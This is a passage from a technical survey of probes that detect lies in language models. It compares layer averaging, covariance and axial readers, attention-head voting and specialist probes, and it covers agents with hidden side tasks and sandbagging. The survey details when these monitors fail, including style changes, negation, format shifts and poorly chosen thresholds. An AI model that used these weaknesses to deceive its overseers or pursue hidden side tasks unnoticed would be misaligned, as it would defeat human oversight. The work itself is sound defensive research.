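Statements with negation provide clearer evidence about layers. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about zero, classifying almost every true statement as false and vice versa. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

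The two truth directions that Bürger and co-workers described explain the change. A probe trained on affirmative statements inverts on negated ones when q, the direction that negation flips, is longer than g, the general one. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each direction, which in the simplified model is proportional to its squared length:

| Layer | Share along g | Share along q | Expected result on negated statements |
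|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | inverted |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | near chance |
| 16 and beyond | larger | smaller, and fading | correct |

Early layers seem to represent the association between Paris and France before the model has processed the "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing. Bürger and co-workers had studied layer 12, where the two directions happen to be about equally strong.

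The inversion also occurs in other small models. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A general truth direction scored 0.954 on negated statements. The directions fitted separately to the two kinds of statement had a cosine of −0.415. If g and q are at right angles, this cosine means q was about 1.6 times as long as g.

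Moving to a later layer doesn't always correct the sign. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested two base models, not yet trained as assistants, at two-thirds of their depth. Probes trained on simple statements still separated negated ones the wrong way round, with strengths of −1.28 and −1.43. After the first stage of assistant training, the strengths on the same test were +0.69 and +3.05. The depth needed for the correct sign therefore depends on the model's training as well as its architecture.

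Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements becomes readable at later layers than the truth of simple facts. Some transfer failures remain even at late layers. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements that required counting among five cities, although a probe trained on the counting statements scored 0.82.

Averaging over layers can make matters worse if it includes inverted ones. Suppose a detector averages six layers whose noise correlates at r = 0.3. On negated statements, the two earliest have a strength of −3 and the other four have a strength of 2. The average gap is then

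(2 × (−3) + 4 × 2) / 6 = 0.33

and the AUROC of the average is 0.64. Any one of the later layers would get 0.92 alone, and the average of those four would get 0.98. Voting limits the damage here, because an inverted layer counts for no more than any other.

Learned weights wouldn't solve the problem if the training data contained only affirmative statements, because the early layers appear very accurate on those. Adding negated statements could lower the early layers' weights, but a probe at one good layer would benefit from the same data. A more distinctive use for several layers is as a warning. If their probes agree on familiar data but start to disagree in a new setting, something has changed, and noticing this requires no labels.

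Once a probe is past the layers that invert, the exact layer may matter little for many kinds of lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in Gemma 2 9B, comparing layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42. The choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of tokens 0.6%. Most of the variation came from the wording of the honest and deceptive prompts. They tested no early layers, so their results don't contradict the findings above.

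### Training in too few styles

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied why deception probes fail in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary data but did much worse when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles raised their average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not in the training data.

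A summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* on the website Papernotes (2026) lists pirate, Shakespearean, slang and sarcastic among the eight new styles. It also reports that a probe trained only on neutral text averaged 0.759 across the eight styles in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the largest model. The repaired version's training data included four of the styles, and its test used the other four.

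Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction. The evidence comes from probes that use principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A probe restricted to the first component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more components recovered the signal.

This is weaker evidence for many signals than it seems. The activations may vary most because of topic or wording, and we have no reason to expect the direction of greatest variation to detect lies best. A linear probe on five components is also a single direction in the full space, as were the probes that scored 0.998 on ordinary data and the ones repaired by training on several styles. The experiment does establish that one direction can be robust to style if it has the right training data.

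The new styles changed how the text sounded, but the task was still to answer factual questions after an instruction to be honest or to lie. A probe trained on several styles may therefore not detect an unprompted lie. According to Papernotes, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been correct, so the probes may detect the instruction to lie more than the lie. Transfer between types of deception remained poor, and Kumar found that choosing a different layer did not solve this.

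### Choosing which components to use

Yoo and Skapars offer a second explanation, which is that the training data already contain a direction that would transfer, but ordinary training finds a different one. They trained probes on role-play and tested them on three other datasets, one of which covers whether the model admits to using insider information.

They found the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, selected some of them, and trained a linear probe on the role-play data using only those. The choice of components made a large difference:

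| Components available to the probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row comes from a greedy search, which starts with no components and repeatedly adds whichever of the 100 most improves AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. It stops when no addition improves AUROC by more than 0.001. On average, it selected between 8 and 15 components, depending on the dataset.

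The probe's weights still come entirely from role-play, but labels from the new dataset decide which components can have a weight. Yoo and Skapars held back a fifth of the new examples at a time for testing, so the probe did not just memorize the answers. But someone who meets a new kind of lie has no labels for it, and anyone who had them could train on them directly. The 0.929 is therefore an upper bound on what selecting components could achieve.

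The 0.881 needs no such labels. A language model looked at the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to be useful for other kinds of deception. One of the highly rated components contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. Keeping the 19 best components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881, so it closed

(0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) = 78%

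of the gap to the greedy search. On sandbagging, it closed only 25%. The third dataset had little room for improvement, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874. These are small tests of one model at one layer, and the insider-trading report dataset has just 61 deceptive examples.

A linear probe on a selected set of components is one direction, as with Kumar's five components. The improvement came from keeping misleading components out of that direction, which averaging many ordinary probes would not do. The components that the ordinary probe relied on most transferred about as poorly as the full activation.

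The components that worked differed from one dataset to another. Only five appeared in the greedy selections for more than one dataset, and the two selections for insider trading had no components in common. This gives some support for using several specialized detectors, but it doesn't rule out a single direction that works on all three datasets. A greedy search can also choose different components when several are almost equally good, especially with so few examples.

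### A change of format

The lie may also be at a different position in the text from the one the probe was trained on. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on the last token of true and false statements in two models with about 8 billion parameters. The probes transferred well to short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly to conversations that continued after the lie, even if they had been trained on short conversations.

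The researchers then ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained any lies. The probe transferred much better to the longer conversations but was slightly less accurate on some short ones. A phrase about counting letters also helped, though less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving the probe the same final words every time, and part from directing the model's attention back to the lie.

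The test was easier than real use in one respect, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which removes any shift in the average score. A monitor that sees one response at a time couldn't do this without first collecting other examples in the same format.

Keeping the format constant can also make a probe look more general than it is. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject detected lies about two others with an AUROC of 1.000. All the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template's surface structure.

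### Which failures more signals could repair

Reading more tokens is the most promising use of extra signals. If a lie appears in the middle of a conversation, its tokens may carry a signal that has faded by the end, and a detector that reads every token might find it. This would not help with every change of format, since the probe that averaged whole responses was the one that inverted on sandbagging.

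Adding more layers helps less. It can protect against choosing a single bad layer if most of the layers have the right sign. When the early layers are the problem, leaving them out is simpler and works better than including them in the average.

If all the probes have learned the same misleading feature, only better data will help. Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth conflicts with a feature that usually accompanies it. In the first, the instructions require an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets. In the second, a scoring rule and worked examples make false answers more probable than true ones. The third gives the model a character who privately believes something false. Each of eight earlier linear probes failed at least one test.

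Their own probe, which is also linear, passed all three tests. They trained it on elementary facts and added examples in which the answer conflicts with the instructions, to break the usual link between truth and obedience. Averaging the eight earlier probes could help on a test most of them pass, but not on one most of them fail for the same reason.

The middle-layer probe ranked knowledge denials well but flagged none of them, so its problem is instead the threshold. A team could correct the threshold using honest responses from the same setting, without more signals or any examples of lies.

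Telling a false "I do not know" from a true one seems to require another signal, because the words are the same and the directions from role-play mostly missed the difference. Al Zami and colleagues found that signal by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer. Averaging more probes trained on the usual honest and deceptive pairs would probably not find it, because those pairs don't vary what the model knows.

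## Direct comparisons of combined detectors and simpler probes

The clearest way to measure what combining signals adds is to train simple and combined detectors on the same data and test them on the same responses. In the largest study of this kind, four ways of combining six layers performed similarly on most large models but very differently on one. Studies of related tasks found small gains from using more layers and a much larger gain from a vote among many weak signals.

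### The FIBS dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues published the largest study in October 2026. Their training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, which differ in topic or format. Half end in a lie and half in an honest reply.

About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added. A transcript might contain a true or false answer, then the question "Did you answer accurately?", then "Yes" or "No". The label applies to that last reply, so "No" is honest after a false answer and a lie after a true one. If the four combinations are equally common, a probe that only detects whether the first answer was false will be right half the time.

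Another 18% are replies that models wrote in deception games, under instructions or pressure to lie, or after a long transcript in which the assistant behaved badly. The remaining 6% are special cases, such as an assistant misreporting the output of a tool. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include any reasoning, and models other than the ones under test wrote nearly all of them.

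### Four detectors that read six layers

All four detectors read the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. They differ in which tokens they read, how they merge the layers and how many weights they have. The last column gives the number of weights in each detector when it is used on Qwen3.5 397B.

| Detector | Tokens it reads | How it merges the layers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
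| Averaged linear probes | Last token | Averages six separate scores | 24,582 |
| Averaged small networks | Last token | Averages six separate scores | 6,294,534 |
| Covariance reader | Final question and reply | Reads all six together | 3,178,881 |
| Axial probe (a small transformer) | Final question and reply | Reads all six together | 7,347,969 |

To score an agent's action, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then run the model with "No" filled in as the reply, and again with "Yes". If the agent has been working on something else, "No" is the lie. The two averaging detectors compute

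score = (1/n) · Σ [σ(sₗ(No)) − σ(sₗ(Yes))], summed over the n layers in use

where sₗ is the raw score of the probe at layer l and σ is the sigmoid function. If one layer's probe gives 2 with "No" and −1 with "Yes", that layer contributes 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61.

The subtraction is meant to cancel anything in the transcript that raises both scores. It works less well for extreme scores, where the sigmoid flattens differences. For example, raw scores of 6 and 3 differ by three, but the layer contributes less than 0.05. Because of the sigmoid, the averaged linear probes are also not equivalent to a single linear probe.

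The researchers leave out any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or more. A probe that always gives 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so this rule removes only layers whose probes have learned almost nothing. It removed no layers here, since the highest loss was 0.51. The rule also would not exclude a layer whose probe does well in training but whose predictions invert on new data, as happens in early layers with negated statements.

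The covariance reader joins the six layers' activations at each token and compresses them to 64 numbers. It averages these over the tokens and measures how the numbers in a second set of 64 vary together from token to token. These covariances capture patterns that averages don't. Suppose two features are each active, at strength 1, on half the tokens. Their averages are 0.5 whether they appear on the same tokens or on different ones, but their covariance is 0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. The detector turns the covariances into 256 learned features and passes them, with the 64 averages, to a linear classifier.

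The axial probe compresses every activation to 256 numbers and processes them in four rounds. Each round first passes information to each token from earlier tokens at the same layer, then mixes information across the six layers within each token. The final score comes from the last token.

In the agent tests, the researchers added the final question and reply. The covariance reader and the axial probe therefore don't read the tokens of the agent's action. Anything they detect about the action must have reached the added question and reply through the model's attention.

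### Results on agents with hidden side tasks

The tests use two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an agent has tools and an ordinary task from a user. In some runs, its system prompt also gives it a hidden side task that the user did not ask for. A judge model marks the first step where the agent works on the side task. That step and all later ones count as deceptive, and all other steps count as honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the probes trained on FIBS without further training.

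The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions. In BashArena runs by Qwen3.5 397B, at a 1% false positive rate, the covariance reader caught 73% of the deceptive steps, while Claude Haiku 5.5, the text monitor with the highest AUROC, caught 35%. But in SHADE-Arena runs by Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol caught slightly more than the best probe (65.1% against 64.5%), with Sol's blocked requests counted as alarms.

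The text monitors could not see the agent's reasoning or the system prompt with the side task, while the agent's activations can reflect everything in its context. This difference in information can't explain the whole result. Steps before the agent starts on the side task count as honest even though the instructions are already in its context, so a detector that registered only the presence of those instructions would flag these steps too. For Qwen3.5 397B, such a detector would have an AUROC of 0.83 on SHADE-Arena and 0.73 on BashArena.

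The comparison among the four detectors is more informative about combining signals. On most of the larger models, their SHADE-Arena AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the two joint readers (the covariance reader and the axial probe) both reached 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the averaged small networks and 0.89 for the averaged linear probes. The gap on Kimi K3 was wider in BashArena, where the joint readers scored between 0.97 and 0.99 across three wordings of the added question and the averaging detectors scored between 0.73 and 0.85.

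Recall at a 1% false-positive rate varies much more, and no detector is best in all four models. The table shows the percentage of deceptive SHADE-Arena steps that each detector caught in each model. Nano, Super and Ultra are the small, medium and large versions of Nvidia's Nemotron-3.

| Model | Averaged linear probes | Averaged small networks | Covariance reader | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
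| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 |

The averaged linear probes caught the most deceptive steps on Nemotron-3 Ultra and by far the fewest on Kimi K3. The two joint readers also differed on Qwen3.5 397B, where the covariance reader caught 73.0% of the deceptive steps and the axial probe caught 50.3%. These figures are somewhat optimistic for every detector, because the researchers set each threshold on the same honest steps they used for testing.

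Nobody has explained why Kimi K3 is different. One possible reason was that its earlier reasoning stays in the context, while the main tests removed the other models' reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked this by keeping Nemotron-3's reasoning, and the joint readers still had no advantage on that model. Changing the added question to ask about "a hidden side task" instead of anything "the user did not ask you to do" raised the averaged linear probes' AUROC on Kimi K3 by 0.06 on SHADE-Arena and 0.12 on BashArena. Someone using a monitor in practice might not know which wording fits.

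The simpler probes may also have been undertrained. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried four learning rates, and the highest worked best for all four detectors. As the rate increased, the linear probes' validation loss fell from 0.62 to 0.50, 0.44 and 0.34, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers acknowledge that a wider search would probably have reduced the loss further.

The choice of optimizer could also explain part of the gap on Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their linear probes with AdamW. EleutherAI, an open research group, found that linear probes trained on averaged activations for ordinary text classification did better with another optimizer, LBFGS. Logistic regression has a single lowest loss, and a suitable optimizer should come close to it. How much of the gap is due to the optimizer is unknown.

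### More training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained each detector on samples of different sizes, from 3,000 transcripts to all 152,980 that were not set aside for validation. On three large models, increasing the sample from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised every detector's average SHADE-Arena AUROC, and nine of the twelve increases were statistically clear.

Most of the increases were small. On Qwen3.5 397B they ranged from 0.003 for the averaged linear probes to 0.010 for the axial probe. On Kimi K3, the averaged small networks gained 0.175, the axial probe 0.026, the averaged linear probes 0.007 and the covariance reader 0.002. With only a quarter of the data, the small networks would have looked far worse. The averaged linear probes gained so little that more data of the same kind seems unlikely to close their gap with the joint readers.

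Once there was enough data, the variety of transcripts mattered less than their number. With 39,000 transcripts in total, taking them from 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

### How a single layer compares

All four detectors in the agent tests use six layers, so the results compare ways of combining signals but don't measure the gain over one direction at one layer. Most of the averaged linear probes' AUROC could come from one good layer, or averaging could have done better than any single layer.

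The appendices do contain some single-layer results on other data. On held-out FIBS transcripts, the six single-layer linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.925 in Qwen3.5 397B, 0.969 in Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.923 in Kimi K3, while both joint readers scored at least 0.997 in all three models. But these transcripts resemble the training data, and the probe averages include the worse layers. Much of the joint readers' advantage also disappeared on the agent tests, where the averaged linear probes came within 0.05 of them on two of the three models.

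A comparison on lies about hidden goals is closer to what is needed. Linear probes at each of the four deeper layers had median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86, and the axial probe had 0.94. Besides reading more layers, the axial probe again read more tokens and had far more weights.

### Attention across layers

Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues compared their combined detector with single layers more directly in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. Their method, CLAP, takes the activation of the response's last token at every layer and compresses each activation to 128 numbers. It then passes the compressed activations as a sequence to a small transformer that learns which layers to attend to.

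CLAP detects hallucinations, which are false answers that may well be mistakes rather than lies. Results on hallucination help compare detector designs, but a design that detects mistakes may not detect lies.

The researchers tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions and one set of reasoning questions. CLAP's average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.025 higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer, depending on the model. In Gemma 2B, a probe on a single attention head did slightly better than CLAP. The last layer is also a rather weak baseline, since probes often work best at somewhat earlier layers.

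A second experiment compared CLAP with stronger baselines. The researchers trained a linear probe at every layer and tested four methods on questions from a new domain: using the last layer's probe, using the probe that had been most accurate in the training domain, using whichever probe was most confident about each response, and taking a majority vote of all the probes. The table gives CLAP's percentage gain in AUROC over each method, averaged over 20 pairs of training and test domains.

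| Model | Last layer | Most accurate layer | Most confident layer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.1 | 1.3 | −1.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 | 5.9 |

CLAP was on average 1.4% more accurate than the most accurate single layer, but it was less accurate in one of the five models. The comparison with the vote, in the last column, is perhaps more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, CLAP was 1.6% worse than the most accurate layer but 5.9% better than the vote, so the vote was roughly 7% worse than that layer. In Vicuna the vote was about 4% worse than the most accurate layer, and in the other three models the two were nearly equal. A vote counts early layers that carry little information as much as the best one.

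### Reading layers and tokens together

*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to tokens. Its detector, ACT-ViT, arranges the activations in a grid of layers by tokens and processes the grid as an image, with a design modelled on the transformers that classify pictures. It consistently outperformed probes that use one token at one layer, again on hallucination. Training it on several language models at once helped substantially, so part of its lead may come from having more training data.

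In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) present a later detector that is simpler in some ways. They argue that learning directly from the full grid risks overfitting when labels are scarce. They read only nine middle layers and reduce all the tokens to a few statistics, such as the highest value of each activation entry. They compress these to 896 numbers without labels, then train a random-forest classifier. They report better results than recent detectors on two models. If that holds up, a good hallucination detector doesn't need every layer or the order of the tokens.

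Sharma and colleagues also point out a weakness in AUROC, the usual score for such detectors. It compares answers to different questions, so a detector can do well just by recognizing hard questions, on which models make more mistakes. Such a detector might give a right and a wrong answer to the same question identical scores, in which case it would get only 0.5, the chance level, if the test compared only answers to the same question. Similarly, a lie detector could score well by recognizing topics if the deceptive and honest responses in a test concern different ones.

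Attention probes isolate the effect of reading more tokens, because they stay at one layer. An attention probe learns a second direction, q, which decides how much weight each token gets:

score = Σ aₜ(v·hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hᵤ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, v is an ordinary probe direction, and the second sum runs over all tokens. If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the score is the plain average. If nearly all the weight goes to the last token, the result is a last-token probe. Versions with several heads learn several pairs of q and v and add their scores.

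An attention probe can represent either averaging or using the last token, so in theory it should do at least as well as both, but training doesn't reliably find the better method. EleutherAI compared the three methods on two collections of ordinary classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story, using two small Gemma models. In the first collection, averaging beat the last token, and an attention probe with eight heads mostly beat averaging, though results with a single head were mixed. In the second collection, the last token beat averaging, and attention probes were not clearly better than the last token.

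### Votes from attention heads

*NoVo* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest success for combining weak signals. The method chooses among candidate answers to a multiple-choice question, so it ranks statements by truth and doesn't detect lies. For each candidate answer, it measures the length (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of every attention head's output at the last token, and uses these lengths as signals instead of probe directions.

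Each attention head votes for the answer that produces its longest output vector or, for some heads, its shortest. A set of 30 labelled questions determines which rule each head uses and which heads are accurate enough to vote. For the main test on TruthfulQA, these 30 came from a separate set of science questions.

On TruthfulQA, single attention heads in Mistral 7B averaged 37.3% accuracy, and the best of the 1,024 heads reached 69.8%. The majority vote reached 78.1%, even though the comparison favored the best head, which the researchers chose using its results on the test itself. Choosing answers by the model's own probabilities gave 53.9% accuracy.

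About 250 heads qualified to vote, with an average accuracy of about 41%. If their errors were independent and the wrong votes were split among several answers, the combined vote would almost always be correct. Its actual accuracy was far lower, at 78.1%, so the heads must make many of the same mistakes. This is the limit that the averaging formula describes.

Ho and colleagues found that adding heads to the vote helped most when their errors had little correlation with those of the heads already voting. Accuracy stopped improving at around 240 heads. Variety mattered as well as number. When the researchers sorted the heads into six groups by which questions they got wrong, removing heads evenly from all six did little damage at first, while removing whole groups one after another caused sharp drops in accuracy.

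NoVo's voting method compares several answers to the same question, so anything about the question that makes a head's output vector longer affects all the answers alike. A lie detector usually sees only one response and can't make this comparison, though the "Yes" and "No" versions of the added question in the FIBS study are a partial substitute. NoVo did worse than the model's own probabilities on some tasks. On one set of sentence-completion questions, it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 75.3% to 63.4%.

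### Layers, tokens, capacity and data

Most of these comparisons change the layers, the tokens, the capacity or the training data together, but a few change only one of them.

The effect of capacity is the easiest to isolate in the FIBS study, because the averaged linear probes and the averaged small networks read the same token at the same six layers and were trained on the same transcripts. In Kimi K3, the small networks had 256 times as many weights as the linear probes, and their AUROC was 0.05 higher. In Nemotron-3 Ultra, the small networks detected fewer of the deceptive steps than the linear probes did.

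The joint readers' lead on Kimi K3 can't be due to capacity, because the covariance reader has half as many weights there as the averaged small networks (5.5 million against 11 million). Its advantage must come from reading several tokens, reading the layers together, or the particular features it computes. Either a joint reader limited to the last token or a covariance reader limited to one layer would separate the first two explanations, but neither was among the four detectors.

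Suresh and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of using more layers. In Llama 7B, a linear probe on the last layer had AUROCs of 0.820 and 0.859 on two sets of factual questions. A linear classifier on all the layers joined together had 0.831 and 0.871, and CLAP's transformer, which uses attention across the layers, had 0.820 and 0.866. On familiar data, reading every layer therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.01, and the transformer did no better than the linear classifier. On questions from a new domain, every version scored below 0.58, and the differences were mostly within the variation between training runs.

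They also compared reading many layers with reading many tokens in Gemma 2B. One detector used attention to pool the last 20 tokens at the best single layer. Another fitted a classifier to the scores of such probes from all the layers. CLAP read one token at every layer. On familiar trivia questions, the three AUROCs were within 0.014 of each other. On questions about cities, CLAP scored 0.790, the best single layer scored 0.723, and the fitted combination, which used the most signals, scored 0.664. This is weak evidence that the fitted combination transfers worse, because the comparison covered only one pair of domains and the standard deviation between runs was 0.04 to 0.05.

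The individual performance of the combined members also matters. The FIBS detectors combine six layers that already had average AUROCs above 0.92 on familiar data, so averaging had little room to improve on them there. NoVo combines hundreds of heads that perform poorly on their own, and it gained eight percentage points over the best one. The majority vote in the CLAP experiments included both strong and weak layers, and it was sometimes worse than a single layer. NoVo avoided this by using its 30 labelled questions to exclude the weakest heads before the vote.

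## One probe per kind of lie, or one probe trained on many kinds

The detectors compared so far combine layers, tokens or attention heads. A team can also keep the layer and tokens fixed and train a separate probe for each kind of lie. In principle, this fixes the most common transfer failure, in which a probe trained on one kind of lie fails to detect another. Specialized probes beat a general one when someone already knows which to use, but otherwise most of the advantage disappears.

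### Probes for sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues (ICML 2026) make a detailed case for specialized probes. They started from the Apollo probe's pairs of honest and deceptive prompts and changed only the wording of the two prompts to make each specialized probe. Their concealment probe, for example, contrasts "Be transparent about the basis for your claims" with an instruction to hide how the model knows things or to omit context.

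A language model wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, taken from a 1991 book. It also wrote seven control pairs for harmless behaviour such as joking, and 34 pairs that reword the general contrast between honest and dishonest. The same factual statement follows both prompts in a pair, so the concealment probe, for example, learns from the effect of an instruction to conceal, not from actual concealment.

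Among the researchers' 2,000 probes in Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the prompts mattered far more than the layer or the tokens. They repeated the analysis in Llama 3.3 70B with a similar result. The table gives each factor's share of the variation in AUROC:

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
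| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues take this as further evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But the prompts are the only difference between the two classes in training, so they were always likely to matter most. The percentages also depend on how much each factor varied, so including an early layer where probes invert would presumably have raised the layer's share.

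### Choosing a specialist with and without labels

The researchers tested their probes on ten datasets of Gemma 2 9B's own responses. Half of the datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that records what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The table shows results for five of the ten datasets and the overall average.

| Dataset | General probe | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
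| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and is asked whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The general probe flagged the truthful answer, while a probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would help explain its score of 0.374 on known facts. Reversing its sign would raise that score to 0.626, which accounts for most of the improvement to 0.697.

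The "best specialist" column requires information a deployed monitor doesn't have. For each dataset, the researchers ran all the specialized probes on the labelled responses and reported the highest score. They call this a post-hoc oracle.

They also tested a way of choosing a probe that a monitor could use. They set aside 150 labelled responses from three of the ten test datasets, picked the single probe that did best on them, and used it on every dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the general probe instead of 0.108. Even this may overstate the gain, because the probe was chosen using responses from some of the test datasets.

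Some of the oracle's lead is due to chance. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, so a probe with a true AUROC of 0.70 would typically score about 0.07 too high or too low. If sixteen such probes had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 0.13 above its true AUROC. The actual inflation is smaller, because all the probes score the same responses and most of the datasets are larger.

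Luck can't explain the whole lead, though. When the researchers picked the best of the 16 specialists on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. But anyone with labels for half a dataset could train a probe on them directly. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases. (They may have learned quirks of the dataset, which a specialist has no chance to do.)

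A better test of choosing a probe in advance used 16 artificial datasets, one for each kind of deception. The matching specialist probe beat the general probe on 12 of them. It ranked in the top three on eight datasets, compared with about three expected by chance. Many of the probes did well on several datasets, so part of what they detect is common to different kinds of deception. The prompts told the model which kind of deception to commit, whereas in practice someone would have to work out the kind from the situation.

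### How many signals the specialists supply

Sixteen probes with different names may still measure much the same thing. Natarajan and colleagues computed the correlation between every pair of probes' scores across all the test responses, then grouped the probes that agreed:

| Probes in the group | Correlations within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84 to 0.97 |
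| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, lying under pressure | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretense | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Counterfeit (invented sources) | none, since it is alone |

With r = 0.9, the averaging formula multiplies the strength of the six probes in the first group by

√(6 / (1 + 5 × 0.9)) = 1.04

A 4% gain in strength would raise an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.70. Adding more probes with the same correlation could never bring the gain above about 5%.

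The formula uses the correlation within one class, but these correlations mix honest and deceptive responses. For probes this weak, correcting for that lowers 0.9 only to about 0.89. Mixing ten datasets may have a larger effect. If all six probes score one dataset higher than another, their scores will correlate even if they rank the responses within each dataset differently. The correlations within a single dataset could therefore be lower.

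Averaging one probe from each of the four groups could help more. It would raise the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76 if the four probes were equally good and their scores correlated at 0.3, which is only a guess.

High correlations also mean that one direction can stand in for a whole group. A single direction for all four groups could be less accurate, however. If the groups' directions were at right angles and the noise was equal in all directions, one direction that covered them equally would have half the strength on each group of that group's own direction. A strength of 3 would fall to 1.5, and the AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.86. For Gemma 2 9B, about four probes therefore seem more sensible than sixteen, and possibly better than one.

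### Four ways to use several specialists

A team with several specialist probes can average their scores, flag a response if any of them fires, train a second classifier on their scores, or route each response to one of them. All four methods need labelled data to train the specialists. The table lists what else each method needs and how it can fail.

| Method | Further data needed | Likely failure on an unfamiliar kind of lie |
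|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | Honest responses, to set a threshold | Probes that don't respond dilute those that do, and inverted probes cancel them |
| Flag if any probe fires | Honest responses, to set every threshold | No probe responds strongly enough to pass its raised threshold |
| Train a second classifier | New honest and deceptive responses of every known kind | Its weights suit familiar lies and may discount the one useful probe |
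| Route to one probe | Examples sorted by the kind of lie to look for | The router still picks a specialist, which may be an inverted one |

Routing is also difficult because most responses are honest, and an honest response doesn't belong to any kind of lie. The router therefore has to identify which kind of lie a situation encourages, such as sandbagging on a safety test, whether or not the model lied.

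A router doesn't have to be very accurate if the specialists are much better than the general probe. Suppose the right specialist has a strength of 3, a wrong one 0.5 and the general probe 2. With thresholds that flag 1% of honest responses, the right specialist catches 75% of lies, a wrong one 3% and the general probe 37%. Routing then beats the general probe if the router is right more than 47% of the time. Flagging a response when any of sixteen independent specialists flags it would catch 44% of lies without a router, so a router would have to be right more than 56% of the time to beat that. With the smaller differences that Natarajan and colleagues measured, the router would have to be right more often.

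Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialist probes, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* proposes a gate that sends each activation to an expert probe, but both leave this to future work. Two smaller systems from 2026 show some of the problems.

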